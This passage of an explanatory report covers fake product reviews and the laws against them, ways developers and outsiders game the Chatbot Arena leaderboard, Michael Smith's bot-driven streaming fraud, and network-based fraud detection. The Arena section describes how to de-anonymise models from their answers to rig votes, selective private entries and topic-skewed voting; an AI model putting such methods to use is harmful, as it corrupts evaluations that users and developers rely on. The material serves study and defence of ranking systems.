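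The rule still makes each fake review more expensive. The review of the vacuum sealer cost $19.40, whereas a written review in Apple's app store, where many downloads are free, cost about $4. But a refunded purchase produces a review and also counts as a sale, so the same payment can improve the product's sales rank.

A purchase requirement also keeps out honest people who bought the product elsewhere. The average hotel in Mayzlin and colleagues' data had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor but only 42 on Expedia, although differences in the sites' popularity may explain part of the gap. A rating based on fewer honest reviews is easier to distort.

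### Reviews written by AI

A language model can write a plausible fake hotel review in a few seconds. There is no firm figure for how many reviews are now written with language models, and such a figure would not measure fraud, because honest customers also use chatbots to tidy up their prose.

AI should matter most on sites that don't require a purchase, where writing the text is much of the work. In the Facebook groups, the main expense was the product and sellers got the writing almost for free, so a model that writes perfect reviews would hardly change the $19.40. It might make fakes harder to recognise from their wording, but Amazon can also look at which accounts review the same products.

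The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has changed its position on companies that supply review-writing tools. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate consumer reviews. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC reopened the settled case on its own initiative in December 2025 and cancelled the order, which the firm called exceptionally rare. A business that posts invented reviews still breaks the FTC's rules, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

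Shopping sites now also use AI to summarise reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that these summaries lean towards the opinions in fake reviews. One possible reason is that the reviews Amazon deleted from the Facebook sellers' products were on average about a fifth longer than those it kept, so they would give a summariser more material. The paper's evidence is indirect, however. It relies partly on an outside website's credibility grades to decide which products probably have fake reviews, and the honest comparison is products sold by Amazon itself, which may differ in many other ways.

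### The American and British laws

Buying reviews was already illegal in the United States when He and colleagues collected their data. In February 2019 the FTC had brought a case against a weight-loss supplement company that bought reviews on Amazon. The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in October 2024, lists the banned practices and allows fines for each violation. Businesses may not create, buy or spread reviews by people who never used the product. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* explains that they also may not make a refund or discount depend on a positive review. That ban covers exactly the deals in the Facebook groups. BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) adds that businesses may not hide reviews because they are negative, or ask employees and relatives for reviews without disclosing the connection.

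Enforcement began slowly. The FTC's first public step was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement What Businesses Need to Know* (2026) reports that some had allegedly paid employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family. On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, partly for alleged violations of the rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties and that Minnesota filed a similar suit at the same time.

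The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a fake review of the vacuum sealer brought in ten extra sales, the seller would profit by about $60. At the maximum fine, buying the review would not be worthwhile if the chance of being fined for it exceeded about 0.1%. The fine is a weaker deterrent in practice because the FTC has to find the seller and collect the money. Of the products that He and colleagues studied, about 70% matched American trademark records, and 84% of those came from sellers in China. The threat is more credible for a local plumber than for an exporter in Shenzhen who can open a new account.

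Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews, and goes further by requiring sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. A duty on the site makes sense if Gandhi and colleagues are right that Amazon gains little from deleting fakes. The duty also falls on the company with the best evidence. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators usually can't see the private data platforms use to detect fakes, which makes it hard to check whether a platform is doing enough.

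## Selective entry and vote rigging on AI model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI language models by asking the public which of two answers is better. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumers, investors and technology companies treat its rankings as evidence of quality. A high place is therefore worth money. Developers choose which models to enter, and anyone can vote. The models do not manipulate their own scores, unlike agents that alter their own tests.

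### From blind votes to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting method. A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score S and predicts the result of any comparison from the difference between two scores:

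P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

The leaderboard's scores are the ones that best fit all the votes. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, A's score should be about 70 points higher than B's. If B also wins 60 of 100 against model C, A's score should be about 141 points higher than C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

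Scores near the top are close together. Hays and colleagues noted that in early 2026 the first-ranked model had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth. That corresponds to a score gap of 56 points, or about three points per place.

### The best of several equal entries

Every score contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a model faces opponents of similar strength whose own scores are well measured, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and six after 3,000.

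Suppose a developer privately enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and each collects 1,000 honest votes. Chance will put some copies above 1200 and some below. If the developer publishes only the best result, its expected score is

1200 + 1.54 × 11 = 1217

A student who submits the best of ten exam results gains the same advantage of 1.54 standard errors. Each additional entry increases the advantage, but by less than the one before.

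| Private entries | Expected gain in standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

At three points per place, a 22-point gain would move a model up about seven places. Readers get little warning from the usual 95% confidence interval, because it is calculated as if the developer had entered the model once. If the published model is the best of 27 equal entries, its true score will lie below the interval about half the time.

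New votes reduce the gain, because the developer did not use them to select the model. If the winner of 27 entries keeps its 1,000 private votes and collects 2,000 more after release, the expected gain falls from 22 points to about seven. If the operators discard the private votes, it falls to zero.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this on the real leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable, since two such scores, each with a standard error of 11 points, will differ by 12 points on average, but a developer could have published only the higher one.

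They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Because the versions differed, the higher score may partly reflect a better model. Choosing the best of several versions is ordinary product development, and it inflates the published score only by the part of the lead that was luck.

### Meta's 27 private variants

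From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled the Arena's comparisons and worked out which companies had entered the anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. No academic laboratory had any. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained.

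When Meta launched Llama 4 in April, it advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The version that people could download was different. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes both statements.

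They also published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when the operators adjusted for style. The downloadable version did much worse. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quoted a user who found it in 32nd place.

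If lucky selection among 27 variants typically gains about seven places, it cannot explain a gap of 30. Most of the gap must come from real differences between the two versions. The votes for the experimental version were presumably honest, so its rank was a fair measure of how much voters liked it, but a poor guide to the model that people could use. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that no rule specifically prohibited testing a customised version, and that Meta had correctly labelled it as experimental.

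### Unequal access to data

Private entries also give a developer data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every question that visitors send to the model, and can use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons. The highest share for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

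To test whether Arena data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data did little for other tasks. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model for the kind of question Arena visitors ask. It is weaker evidence about the Arena's own ranking, because a language model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard.

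### What the operators disputed

Singh and several of her co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. The operators also had an interest, because their reputation depends on the ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the findings.

The main disagreement was about how much private testing could raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave two quite different simulation results, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected, fairly, that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was far smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table above. Both sides accept that the gain exists,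 but LMArena adds that it shrinks as new votes arrive.

The operators also pointed out that the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer with several entries can exploit chance differences.

Another dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and said the true share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones. The two categories together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

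On fairness, LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine variants since January. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

The operators also defended private testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But style can also sway voters, and it accounted for some of the experimental Maverick's appeal.

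### Changes of policy up to 2026

The new rules deal more firmly with the Llama 4 problem than with private testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The developer must release the model within two weeks and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

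Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and would have applied the label only to models from developers that tested more than ten at once. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify the threshold or whether the private votes remain in the final score. Arena can leave out old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the first of that month.

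Arena now also shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's rank, based on the confidence intervals, so readers can see that a model in fourth place might belong in ninth. But the range is calculated as if the best of 27 entries were the only one, so it does not correct for selection.

Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger measures, publishing every private score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test ends. Arena does not let anyone stop a test of a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score.

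### Entering copies in public

A developer can also benefit from luck without hiding anything, by listing several nearly identical models on the public leaderboard and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this using the Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. They assumed that every vote was honest and that the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly. Even so, some models gained seven or more places from a single additional copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes.

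They proposed requiring developers to rank their own models in advance, and not letting any model score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model, and the copy ranked first scores 1190 while the second scores 1210, the second drops to 1190. The developer's best score is always the first copy's, so a second copy gives no extra chance of a lucky result.

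The rule would work badly if a developer did not know which of its models was better, because a good model ranked second could lose points to a bad one ranked first. Hays and colleagues therefore also described a version that ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models.

### Recognising a model from its answer

Rigging votes is harder on the Arena than on an ordinary review site, because voters don't know which models they are judging. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this protection is weak. The researchers, some of whom had helped build the Arena, told its operators about the problem in August 2024, before publishing.

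The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it, but the Arena discards votes on conversations that reveal a name. Huang and colleagues instead chose questions in advance and collected 50 answers to each from 22 models. They then trained a simple program to recognise a model from the words it used. With the best questions, the program was more than 95% accurate at telling whether a given model had written an answer. Questions about mathematics or in languages other than English worked especially well.

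The researchers simulated the attack offline, using about 1.7 million past votes, and did not tamper with the real leaderboard. The simulated attacker voted for one model whenever the program recognised it. It took 696 votes to raise the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to raise the fifth-placed model to first. At the bottom of the table, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes were enough to move one from 129th to 125th.

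The attacker has to ask many more questions than they cast votes, because the Arena chooses which models answer and the target rarely appears. Those 696 votes required about 45,000 questions, or about 65 per vote.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) described how attackers can waste fewer questions by also voting in comparisons that do not include the target model. Suppose B beats A in 52 of 100 votes, and A and B each beat C in 60 of 100. B then ranks first. If an attacker adds seven votes for C over B, A moves into first place, even though none of the added votes are for A. The false votes lower B's score and raise C's, so A's wins over C count for more. In simulations, this method needed only hundreds of false votes.

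### What the protections cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues divided the cost of an attack into three parts: building the program that recognises the model, obtaining accounts, and paying for each question or vote. With no protections, nearly all of the cost is building the program, which they estimated at $440. The Arena already had software to block bots, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. During the collaboration, its operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

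Requiring logins alone would add little to an attacker's costs. If each account could send 50 questions, an attacker sending 45,000 would need 900 accounts. These would cost $234 at $0.26 each, the price the Cambridge researchers found for verifying a fake American account. Rejecting repeated questions would raise the cost of the attack to about $99,000, because the attacker would have to retrain the program for each new question, at about $2.20 a time. A large AI developer could still afford that, so the risk of exposure is probably the stronger deterrent. A developer promoting its own model can also avoid the training cost by recording the model's answers and looking for matches.

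The operators can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who instead followed the published ranking. Adding small random errors to the published scores would expose the second group but make the leaderboard less accurate. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking, though an attacker who copied ordinary voters would be hard to notice.

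*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no false votes. Someone who wants to promote a model asks questions only in an area where it does unusually well, then votes honestly. In simulations with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models, adding as many as 10,000 comparisons in Hungarian raised one of Reka's models from 33rd place to 18th. The number of votes required grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard, so the same change on the Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes, might take half a million. The Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the simulation.

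Logins and bot checks would make these votes harder to cast in bulk, but a check for dishonest judgements would find nothing wrong with them. The operators could look for a sudden rise in Hungarian questions, but a careful attacker would choose a less obvious category. Fleisig and colleagues gained up to 14 places by sorting questions by traits such as creativity or mathematical content.

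## How manipulation is detected

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play his own songs on services such as Spotify and YouTube Music, to earn royalties rather than a chart position. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), he pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and was sentenced on 6 October. RouteNote's *First US streaming fraud case AI music* reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. His case is unusually informative because prosecutors published emails in which he explained how he planned to avoid detection.

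### Seven plays a song, 636 plays an account

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, describes a plan that Smith emailed himself in October 2017. He had 52 accounts with companies that rent out computers, and ran 20 listener accounts through each. Each of the 1,040 listener accounts could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, he expected to earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

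These plays can look strange or normal depending on how one adds them up. The table assumes Smith spread them over 100,000 songs, though he had far fewer in 2017 and hundreds of thousands later.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Plays a day in each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Song | 100,000 | 7 |
| Listener account | 1,040 | 636 |
| Rented computer account | 52 | 12,720 |
| Owner of the songs | 1 | 661,440 |

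A song with seven plays a day looks like any other obscure song, so fake plays are easier to detect by counting plays per account. An account with 636 plays a day would need almost 32 hours to play them at three minutes each. Smith could have fitted them into a day only if the account never paused and the average play lasted no more than two and a quarter minutes.

Smith worried most about the number of plays per song. In October 2018 he told two partners that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In May 2019 he wrote that a song "comes down" if it gets too many plays. The head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Knuckles".

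The indictment somewhat exaggerates how thinly the plays were spread. It describes a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs as a couple of plays each, but a billion plays over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each. Over a year, that is still only about 55 plays per song per day.

He also began using more accounts, as many as 10,000 at times. In February 2024 he boasted of $12 million in royalties and more than four billion plays since 2019, or about 2.1 million plays a day. If 10,000 accounts had shared those plays equally, each would have played about 214 songs a day, or nearly 11 hours of music, which is as much as a café might play.

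Making each account's listening look ordinary would have been expensive. Smith's own totals imply that he earned about 0.3 cents per play. If a place on a family subscription cost $3 a month, an account playing 636 songs a day would bring in $57 a month, but one playing a more ordinary 40 would bring in $3.60, barely enough to cover the subscription, let alone the computers and the people he paid to open accounts. New songs were much cheaper. His contract with the AI company set a minimum fee of $2,000 a month for up to 10,000 songs, or as little as 20 cents each, although the company could claim 15% of his streaming revenue if that was more. Smith could evade a check on songs at little cost, but a strict check on accounts would have taken most of his profit.

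### Warnings from 2018 to 2023

The first recorded warning came on 6 March 2018 from a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services. The distributor told Smith that one of his songs fitted the usual criteria for streaming abuse. He said he had no intention of committing fraud and asked it to release the song anyway. That October the distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases. He called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal.

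In March 2019 a streaming service told a different distributor that Smith had committed fraud. He demanded proof, complained that the service was withholding his money, and asked it to reinstate his music. In March 2023 he promised a third distributor that he would not fake plays.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that collects American songwriters' royalties from streaming services, stopped paying Smith that spring. His representatives asked for proof and insisted he had written the songs himself. Kris Ahrend, the MLC's chief executive, later said it had "identified and challenged the alleged misconduct" (The Washington Times, 2024). Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, six and a half years after the first warning.

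Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) argues that Smith learned from the warnings how to avoid the next one. The dates only partly support this. He asked for "a TON of content" on 4 October 2018, and it is unclear from the indictment whether the distributor's second warning came before or after that. But in late December he wrote that he needed many songs quickly to get around the services' anti-fraud policies, so by then he was certainly adapting to them.

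### Why the money kept coming

The early warnings concerned particular songs and releases rather than Smith himself, so he could upload other songs under other artists' names or find another distributor. A streaming service could see the accounts playing his music, but only on its own platform. A distributor knew who had uploaded the songs but would not normally know who was listening. The MLC could add up a songwriter's plays across services, but it handled only one kind of royalty. The services paid recording royalties separately, through distributors, so the MLC's decision did not stop those payments.

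The streaming services also had little money at stake. They generally pay out a set percentage of their revenue, divided among the songs' owners in proportion to plays. Fake plays therefore take money from other musicians without changing the total a service pays out, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. Smith also put $1.3 million of his royalties on debit cards from about 2020 to 2023 to buy subscriptions for his accounts. Complete Music Update's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* notes that on many services a fraudster can collect more in royalties than the subscriptions cost. The services do still have their reputations and their relations with record labels to protect.

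The musicians who did lose money were unlikely to catch Smith, because their individual losses were small and gave them little reason to investigate. He took about $1.2 million a year on average, so a musician entitled to one hundred-thousandth of the royalties would have lost about $12 a year. According to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026), Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this, but the lawyers may have been right about most individual musicians.

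### Comparing like with like

The oldest way to detect manipulation is to choose a comparison group, work out its normal range, and ask for an explanation of any number far outside it. SoundScan caught the Raleigh shop this way.

Smith's total was an extreme outlier once somebody added up plays by owner. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports that his songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million, according to Novaknown. The comparison overstates Smith's lead a little, because he bought family plans for his bots while Swift's listeners used every kind of subscription. But 80.9 million plays in a month for an unknown musician would still need an extraordinary explanation.

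An earlier fraud in Denmark also stood out because of how much money one person received. According to Lewis Silkin, a Danish man who faked plays of hundreds of songs became the country's 46th highest-earning composer between 2014 and 2017. A fraudster can invent any number of artists, but the money has to reach somebody, and dividing it among many recipients requires more false identities or accomplices.

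Nobody seems to have published how often these checks miss fraud or accuse honest people. Smith's case shows only that evidence of the fraud existed. The comparison group can also contain fraud. If half the songs in a genre have fake plays, a song with fake plays will look normal and songs without them will look weak.

### Accounts that act together

Smith's accounts might each have passed as an eager listener with fewer plays, but they would still all have been playing the same obscure songs. Real fans of obscure music rarely share thousands of favourites with the same thousand strangers. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) calls this kind of overlap synchrony and describes it as the main pattern that fraud detectors try to capture.

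To find such a group, an analyst draws a network with accounts on one side, products or songs on the other, and a link wherever an account has reviewed or played something. A simple measure of suspicion is

density = number of links / (number of accounts + number of products)

*No Place to Hide* (2018) uses a weighted density in which more suspicious links and accounts count for more. A large network has too many possible groups to test them all, so detection programs use shortcuts. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes one, an algorithm of the same name. It starts with the whole network, removes the account or product with the least suspicious links, recalculates the density, and repeats until nothing is left. It then reports the densest group found along the way.

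In an invented example, four fake accounts each review the same three products, which makes 12 links. Six honest customers each review two of six other products, which makes another 12. To look normal, each fake account also reviews one of those six products, with no two fake accounts choosing the same one. The network has 28 links among ten accounts and nine products, so its density is 28/19, or 1.47.

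The algorithm first removes a member with only two links, such as an honest customer, and the density falls to 26/18, or 1.44. It then removes the remaining honest customers and their products, because the fake accounts and the products they promote always have at least three links. This leaves the four fake accounts and their three products, which have 12 links among seven members, a density of 1.71. Removing one more account lowers the density to 1.5, so the algorithm correctly reports the seven members.

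The extra reviews did not protect the fake accounts, because their group's density depends only on links inside the group. A cruder test might measure the share of an account's reviews that went to the promoted products. Each fake account could lower that share from 100% to 25% by writing nine unrelated reviews, but the group's density would stay at 1.71.

The choice of unrelated products does matter. If all four accounts reviewed the same popular phone charger, adding the charger to the group would raise its density to 16/8, or 2, and the algorithm would flag an innocent seller. FRAUDAR reduces this risk by giving less weight to links to popular products, since thousands of people may review the same charger without knowing one another.

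Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follower links. The algorithm found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. The true share that bought followers may be higher, because some buyers don't post such tweets. The test did not measure how many other buyers the algorithm missed.

A manipulator can defeat the method by using more accounts. In the invented example, 12 fake accounts writing one review each would still give the three products 12 reviews, but the group's density would be only 12/15, or 0.8. The honest part of the network, with a density of 1, would look more suspicious. Hiding this way takes three times as many accounts. Hooi and colleagues calculated upper limits on how many fake links a group of a given size can have without being caught, so the method limits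 how much fraud can go undetected.

Analysts can also link accounts by what they have in common besides products. *No Place to Hide* builds such a network from values shared by several records, according to the *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019). Smith gave his accounts different names and hid their location, but paid for many of them with cards from one company in Manhattan. A streaming service that linked accounts by card issuer might have found his, though it would also have linked the honest employees of businesses that used cards from the same issuer.

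Honest groups can be dense too. The BTS fans who bought extra copies of "Butter" acted together because they loved the band, and the first customers of a small publisher may all review the same six books. Density is therefore good evidence that people are connected, but much weaker evidence that anyone paid them.

Detecting manipulation quickly is also difficult. *Dupin* (2025) describes fraud detection at Grab, a Southeast Asian food delivery and payments company, where small groups make repeated transactions to abuse coupons and rebates. Such companies need to find these groups within seconds in networks with billions of links.

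### Reviewers in common

The Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook had a problem similar to Smith's. Each seller may have hired different people from the last, but they all hired from the same groups, so their products could share reviewers. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) connected products that had reviewers in common and found that products whose sellers bought reviews were tightly clustered.

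In an invented example, two sellers each hire 30 reviewers at random from the same 5,000 people. The chance that they have at least one reviewer in common is about one in six. If two honest products each attracted 30 reviewers at random from 50 million customers, the chance would be about one in 56,000. Honest products overlap more than this in practice, because real customers don't choose at random. People who buy a cot also buy nappies, for example. But several shared reviewers between a cot and a fishing reel would be hard to explain.

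He and colleagues could check their method against sellers they had watched recruiting reviewers. Earlier researchers often had to rely on invented reviews or guess which ones were fake. He and colleagues reported high accuracy, including for a version that grouped products without any examples of known cheats. However, some of the products they used as honest comparisons may not have been honest, because their sellers may have bought reviews elsewhere.

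Sellers can evade a program that analyzes review text by asking reviewers for better writing or by using a language model. Evading this method costs more because a seller needs reviewers who have not worked for other sellers, and such people are scarce in groups whose members constantly review products for refunds. The classifier in *RacketStore* similarly relied on habits that promotion workers could give up only by earning less. A seller with enough money could still recruit new reviewers for each product, and the method would probably miss them.

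### Buying from the people who sell fakes

Outlier and network methods infer which events are fake, whereas an investigator who buys fake events knows which ones they are. The investigator sets up a page or app that nobody has a reason to visit or install, pays for followers or installs, and records everything that arrives. These known fakes can then help identify others from the same supplier.

Farooqi and colleagues did this with their voice recorder. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) went further in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*. They bought more than 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, and used the sellers' registration habits to identify several million more. Twitter helped them disable 95% of these. When the researchers immediately ordered more, 90% arrived already suspended.

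The sellers recovered quickly. Two weeks later, only 54% of newly bought accounts were already suspended on delivery. A detector trained on one batch of fakes learns the methods the seller used to make it, and the seller can change those methods, so investigators have to keep buying new accounts.

Investigators can also buy fakes repeatedly to estimate how many a platform misses, which the platform's own records cannot show. If an investigator buys 1,000 reviews and 700 are still visible after a month, the platform has missed about 70% of that seller's work. That rate may not apply to other sellers, because those who advertise to strangers are the easiest to buy from and probably among the least careful. Smith, by contrast, ran most of his scheme himself. Undercover purchases also fund fraudsters and briefly mislead the public, so investigators have good reason to use unknown products and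 small orders.

### When a good detector removes honest work

A streaming service has the same problem as an app store looking for promotion workers' phones, because most of what it examines is honest. In a hypothetical example, a service has ten million songs, and 100,000 of them, or 1%, have fake plays. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest songs.

| Songs | Flagged | Not flagged |
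|---|---:|---:|
| Manipulated | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 9,801,000 |

If the service removes every flagged song, it will remove 99,000 legitimate songs, slightly more than the number of manipulated ones, so a musician whose song is removed has about an even chance of being innocent.

A second test can reduce wrongful removals. Suppose the service removes a song only when two tests with these error rates both flag it. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the service will wrongly remove 990 legitimate songs while still catching 90,250 manipulated ones. But the errors are usually related. A song that genuinely becomes popular overnight in one country may fail both a test for sudden growth and a test for geographic concentration.

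The invented detector's flags are more often correct where fraud is common. Townhall reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, considers up to 85% of plays of AI-generated songs to be fraudulent. If the detector judged individual plays in such a category with the same error rates, only about two in every 1,000 flagged plays would be genuine. Honest musicians in that category would still be more likely to be suspected than those outside it.

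These numbers also help explain why Smith's denials were useful to him. A distributor that sends thousands of warnings will receive thousands of denials, and many of them will be true. Smith told one service that he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. An honest musician could say the same, since a promoter can buy fake plays without telling the client, and a stranger apparently bought plays for Malcolm Todd. Smith also demanded proof, as an innocent person would. But a service that explains exactly what it noticed shows a guilty customer how to avoid detection next time.

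A distributor could have checked whether other warnings pointed to the same person. By March 2019, two distributors and several services had reason to suspect Smith. If their judgements were independent, they were unlikely to all be wrong. They may not have been fully independent, since the first distributor's second warning relied on reports from services, but a shared record would have made each new denial less convincing. The music industry formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 partly to share such information, according to WIPO Magazine.

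### Correction lag

In June 2019, Smith said his uncorrected plays were earning him about $110,000 a month. He claimed to have earned $12 million from 2019 onwards, so nearly all the money came after the distributor's two warnings in 2018.

Late detection does more harm when the manipulator has already been paid. Spotify's correction came too late for the bet on "Earrings", and Amazon's deletions came too late for most review campaigns. Royalties should be easier to protect, because a collecting body can hold the money while it investigates, as the MLC did in 2023. Withholding royalties for a few months also hurts an honest songwriter less than removing their songs.

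A service that corrects faster also has to decide on less evidence. If a song gets 5,000 plays from one city on its first day, the plays might come from a bot farm or from people who heard the song on local radio. A month later, real listeners will probably have saved the song, searched for the singer or played something else, and most bots will not have. A service that acts on the first day will catch more fraud before it makes money, but it will also accuse more honest musicians.

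Long delays also make fraud harder to measure. The known cases are those that somebody eventually caught, so they leave out fraudsters who were more careful than Smith. On 7 October 2026, the day after Smith's sentencing, the US Copyright Office opened a public inquiry at Congress's request. In *Music Streaming Fraud*, the Office asks how common such fraud is, how well existing methods deter it, and whether the remedy should be voluntary measures, regulation or a new law. The first round of comments closed on 23 November, and replies are due by 21 December.

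Existing estimates come mostly from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp detects streaming fraud, told WIPO Magazine that the fraud takes at least a billion dollars a year from royalties. He multiplies an assumed share of fake plays by the size of the market, so the accuracy of his estimate depends on that assumption. The MLC (2024) announced in August 2024 that it would use Beatdapp's services alongside its own checks.

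### Outsiders with money at stake

Caleb Davies, the bettor who raised the alarm about "Earrings", had money at stake and needed only public charts to find the anomaly. Musicians who lost perhaps $12 a year to Smith had much less reason to investigate, but an organisation such as the MLC can act for all songwriters, whose combined losses are large enough to justify an investigation.

An outsider who loses money from fraud also gains from accusing the innocent. For example, a hotel could report a rival's honest reviews as fake. A ranking body should therefore treat such a complaint as a reason to investigate, then rely on evidence that the complainant did not supply.

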